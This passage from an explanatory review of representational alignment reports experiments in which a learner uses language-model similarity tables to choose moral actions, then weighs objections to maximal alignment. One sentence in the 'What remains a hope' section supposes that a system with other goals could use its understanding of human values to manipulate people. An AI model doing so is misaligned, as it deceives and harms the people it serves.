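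The test of this idea used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. Two hundred people rated the similarity of pairs of actions. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty, with 20 people for each quality.

The learner was a simple statistical model with a fixed table of similarities between the actions. Suppose it is given morality scores of 10 for stealing a quarter and 70 for buying a coffee, which are −40 and +20 relative to a midpoint of 50. If these two actions have no similarity to each other, the learner can predict a new action's score by multiplying each relative score by that action's similarity to the new one and adding the results. Refusing to pay the taxi driver might have a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the coffee.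 The prediction is then 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × 20 = −28, or 22 on the original scale. A table that groups actions by topic might reverse the two similarities, because the coffee and the taxi both involve paying for something. The prediction would then be 58, which rates cheating the driver as acceptable.

Wynn and colleagues took similarity tables from 20 language models. The tables' correlations with the human table ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. In each run, the learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, receiving a noisy version of the human rating after each choice. It then chose among the other 25 without feedback. On these new actions, learners with more human-like tables chose actions that were more moral on average (a correlation of 0.63) and chose fewer that scored below 50 (−0.69).

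The evidence for safer behaviour during learning is weaker. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, learners with more human-like tables took slightly more actions scoring below 50. The researchers explain that most of these actions scored just below the cut-off, and that the same learners took far fewer severely bad actions. For difficulty, a more human-like table did not help with new actions, perhaps because what people find difficult depends on their own abilities.

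Two further experiments support the idea that the similarities themselves matter. In the first, the researchers gradually replaced each embedding model's similarity table with the human one, and performance improved for every model. This experiment changed alignment directly instead of comparing models that differ in many ways. In the second, they tried a table based on the number of characters in each description. When the learner had to choose moral actions, its average score during learning was 80 with the human table and 44 with the character table. When the reward was the length of the description, the character table did better, at 80 against 70, so human similarities are not the best guide to every goal.

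However, the human table may contain part of the answer. People might call two actions similar because both are wrong, and the table would then reflect moral judgments as well as a general understanding of the actions. Researchers could check this by asking people to ignore right and wrong when rating similarity.

The researchers also had nine chatbots, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, choose actions directly from the descriptions. Most averaged less than one bad action per run, which left little room for improvement. The correlation between alignment and average score was only 0.1. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, had already been trained extensively on human preferences, so the task was probably too easy to test them properly.

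### What remains a hope

These experiments show that human-like similarities help a simple learner predict average ratings of short descriptions, but not that aligning the internal representations of a deployed system would make it safe. The learner's reward was the human rating, so it had no competing goal. A system with other goals could use an accurate understanding of what people value to manipulate them. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient for value alignment.

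Reducing values to a single number per action also loses information about how they relate to one another, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues. A score of 40 could mean that an action is mildly unkind or that it breaks a promise for a good reason. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and averaging them removed disagreements between individuals.

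The U-shaped model gives theoretical support to the claim that shared representations make communication more reliable, because a closely aligned student in that model needs fewer answers. But the experiments on 491 networks measured classification, not conversations with people. Researchers could test the claim by having people teach new categories to aligned and unaligned versions of the same network and counting the examples each version needs.

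### The case against maximal alignment

Some tasks require distinctions that people don't make. An edible mushroom and a poisonous one may look almost the same to most people, but a system that identifies mushrooms has to tell them apart. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention protein folding and drug design, where a network should match the laws that govern molecules rather than human intuitions about them. In Peterson and colleagues' early experiment, reweighting features to match similarity ratings also made a classifier worse at distinguishing animals in ordinary photographs.

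One reply is that careful methods such as gLocal and AligNet needn't remove these distinctions. AligNet improved one-shot accuracy on several specialized data sets. This reply answers the objection to careless methods better than it answers the objection to perfect alignment. If people's judgments place two mushrooms at the same point, a network can't match those judgments exactly and still tell the mushrooms apart. Keeping the original vectors alongside the aligned ones would let each task use whichever works better.

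Human judgments can also carry prejudice, which an aligned network may reproduce or amplify. The original network may already have learned similar prejudices from its training data. The THINGS choices contain little direct information about social groups, since Hebart and colleagues removed people in particular roles from the list of concepts. This limits the prejudice the choices can add, but they also can't correct SigLIP's existing associations about people when AligNet labels photographs that include them. Researchers could check for harm by comparing how the network groups photographs of people before and after alignment.
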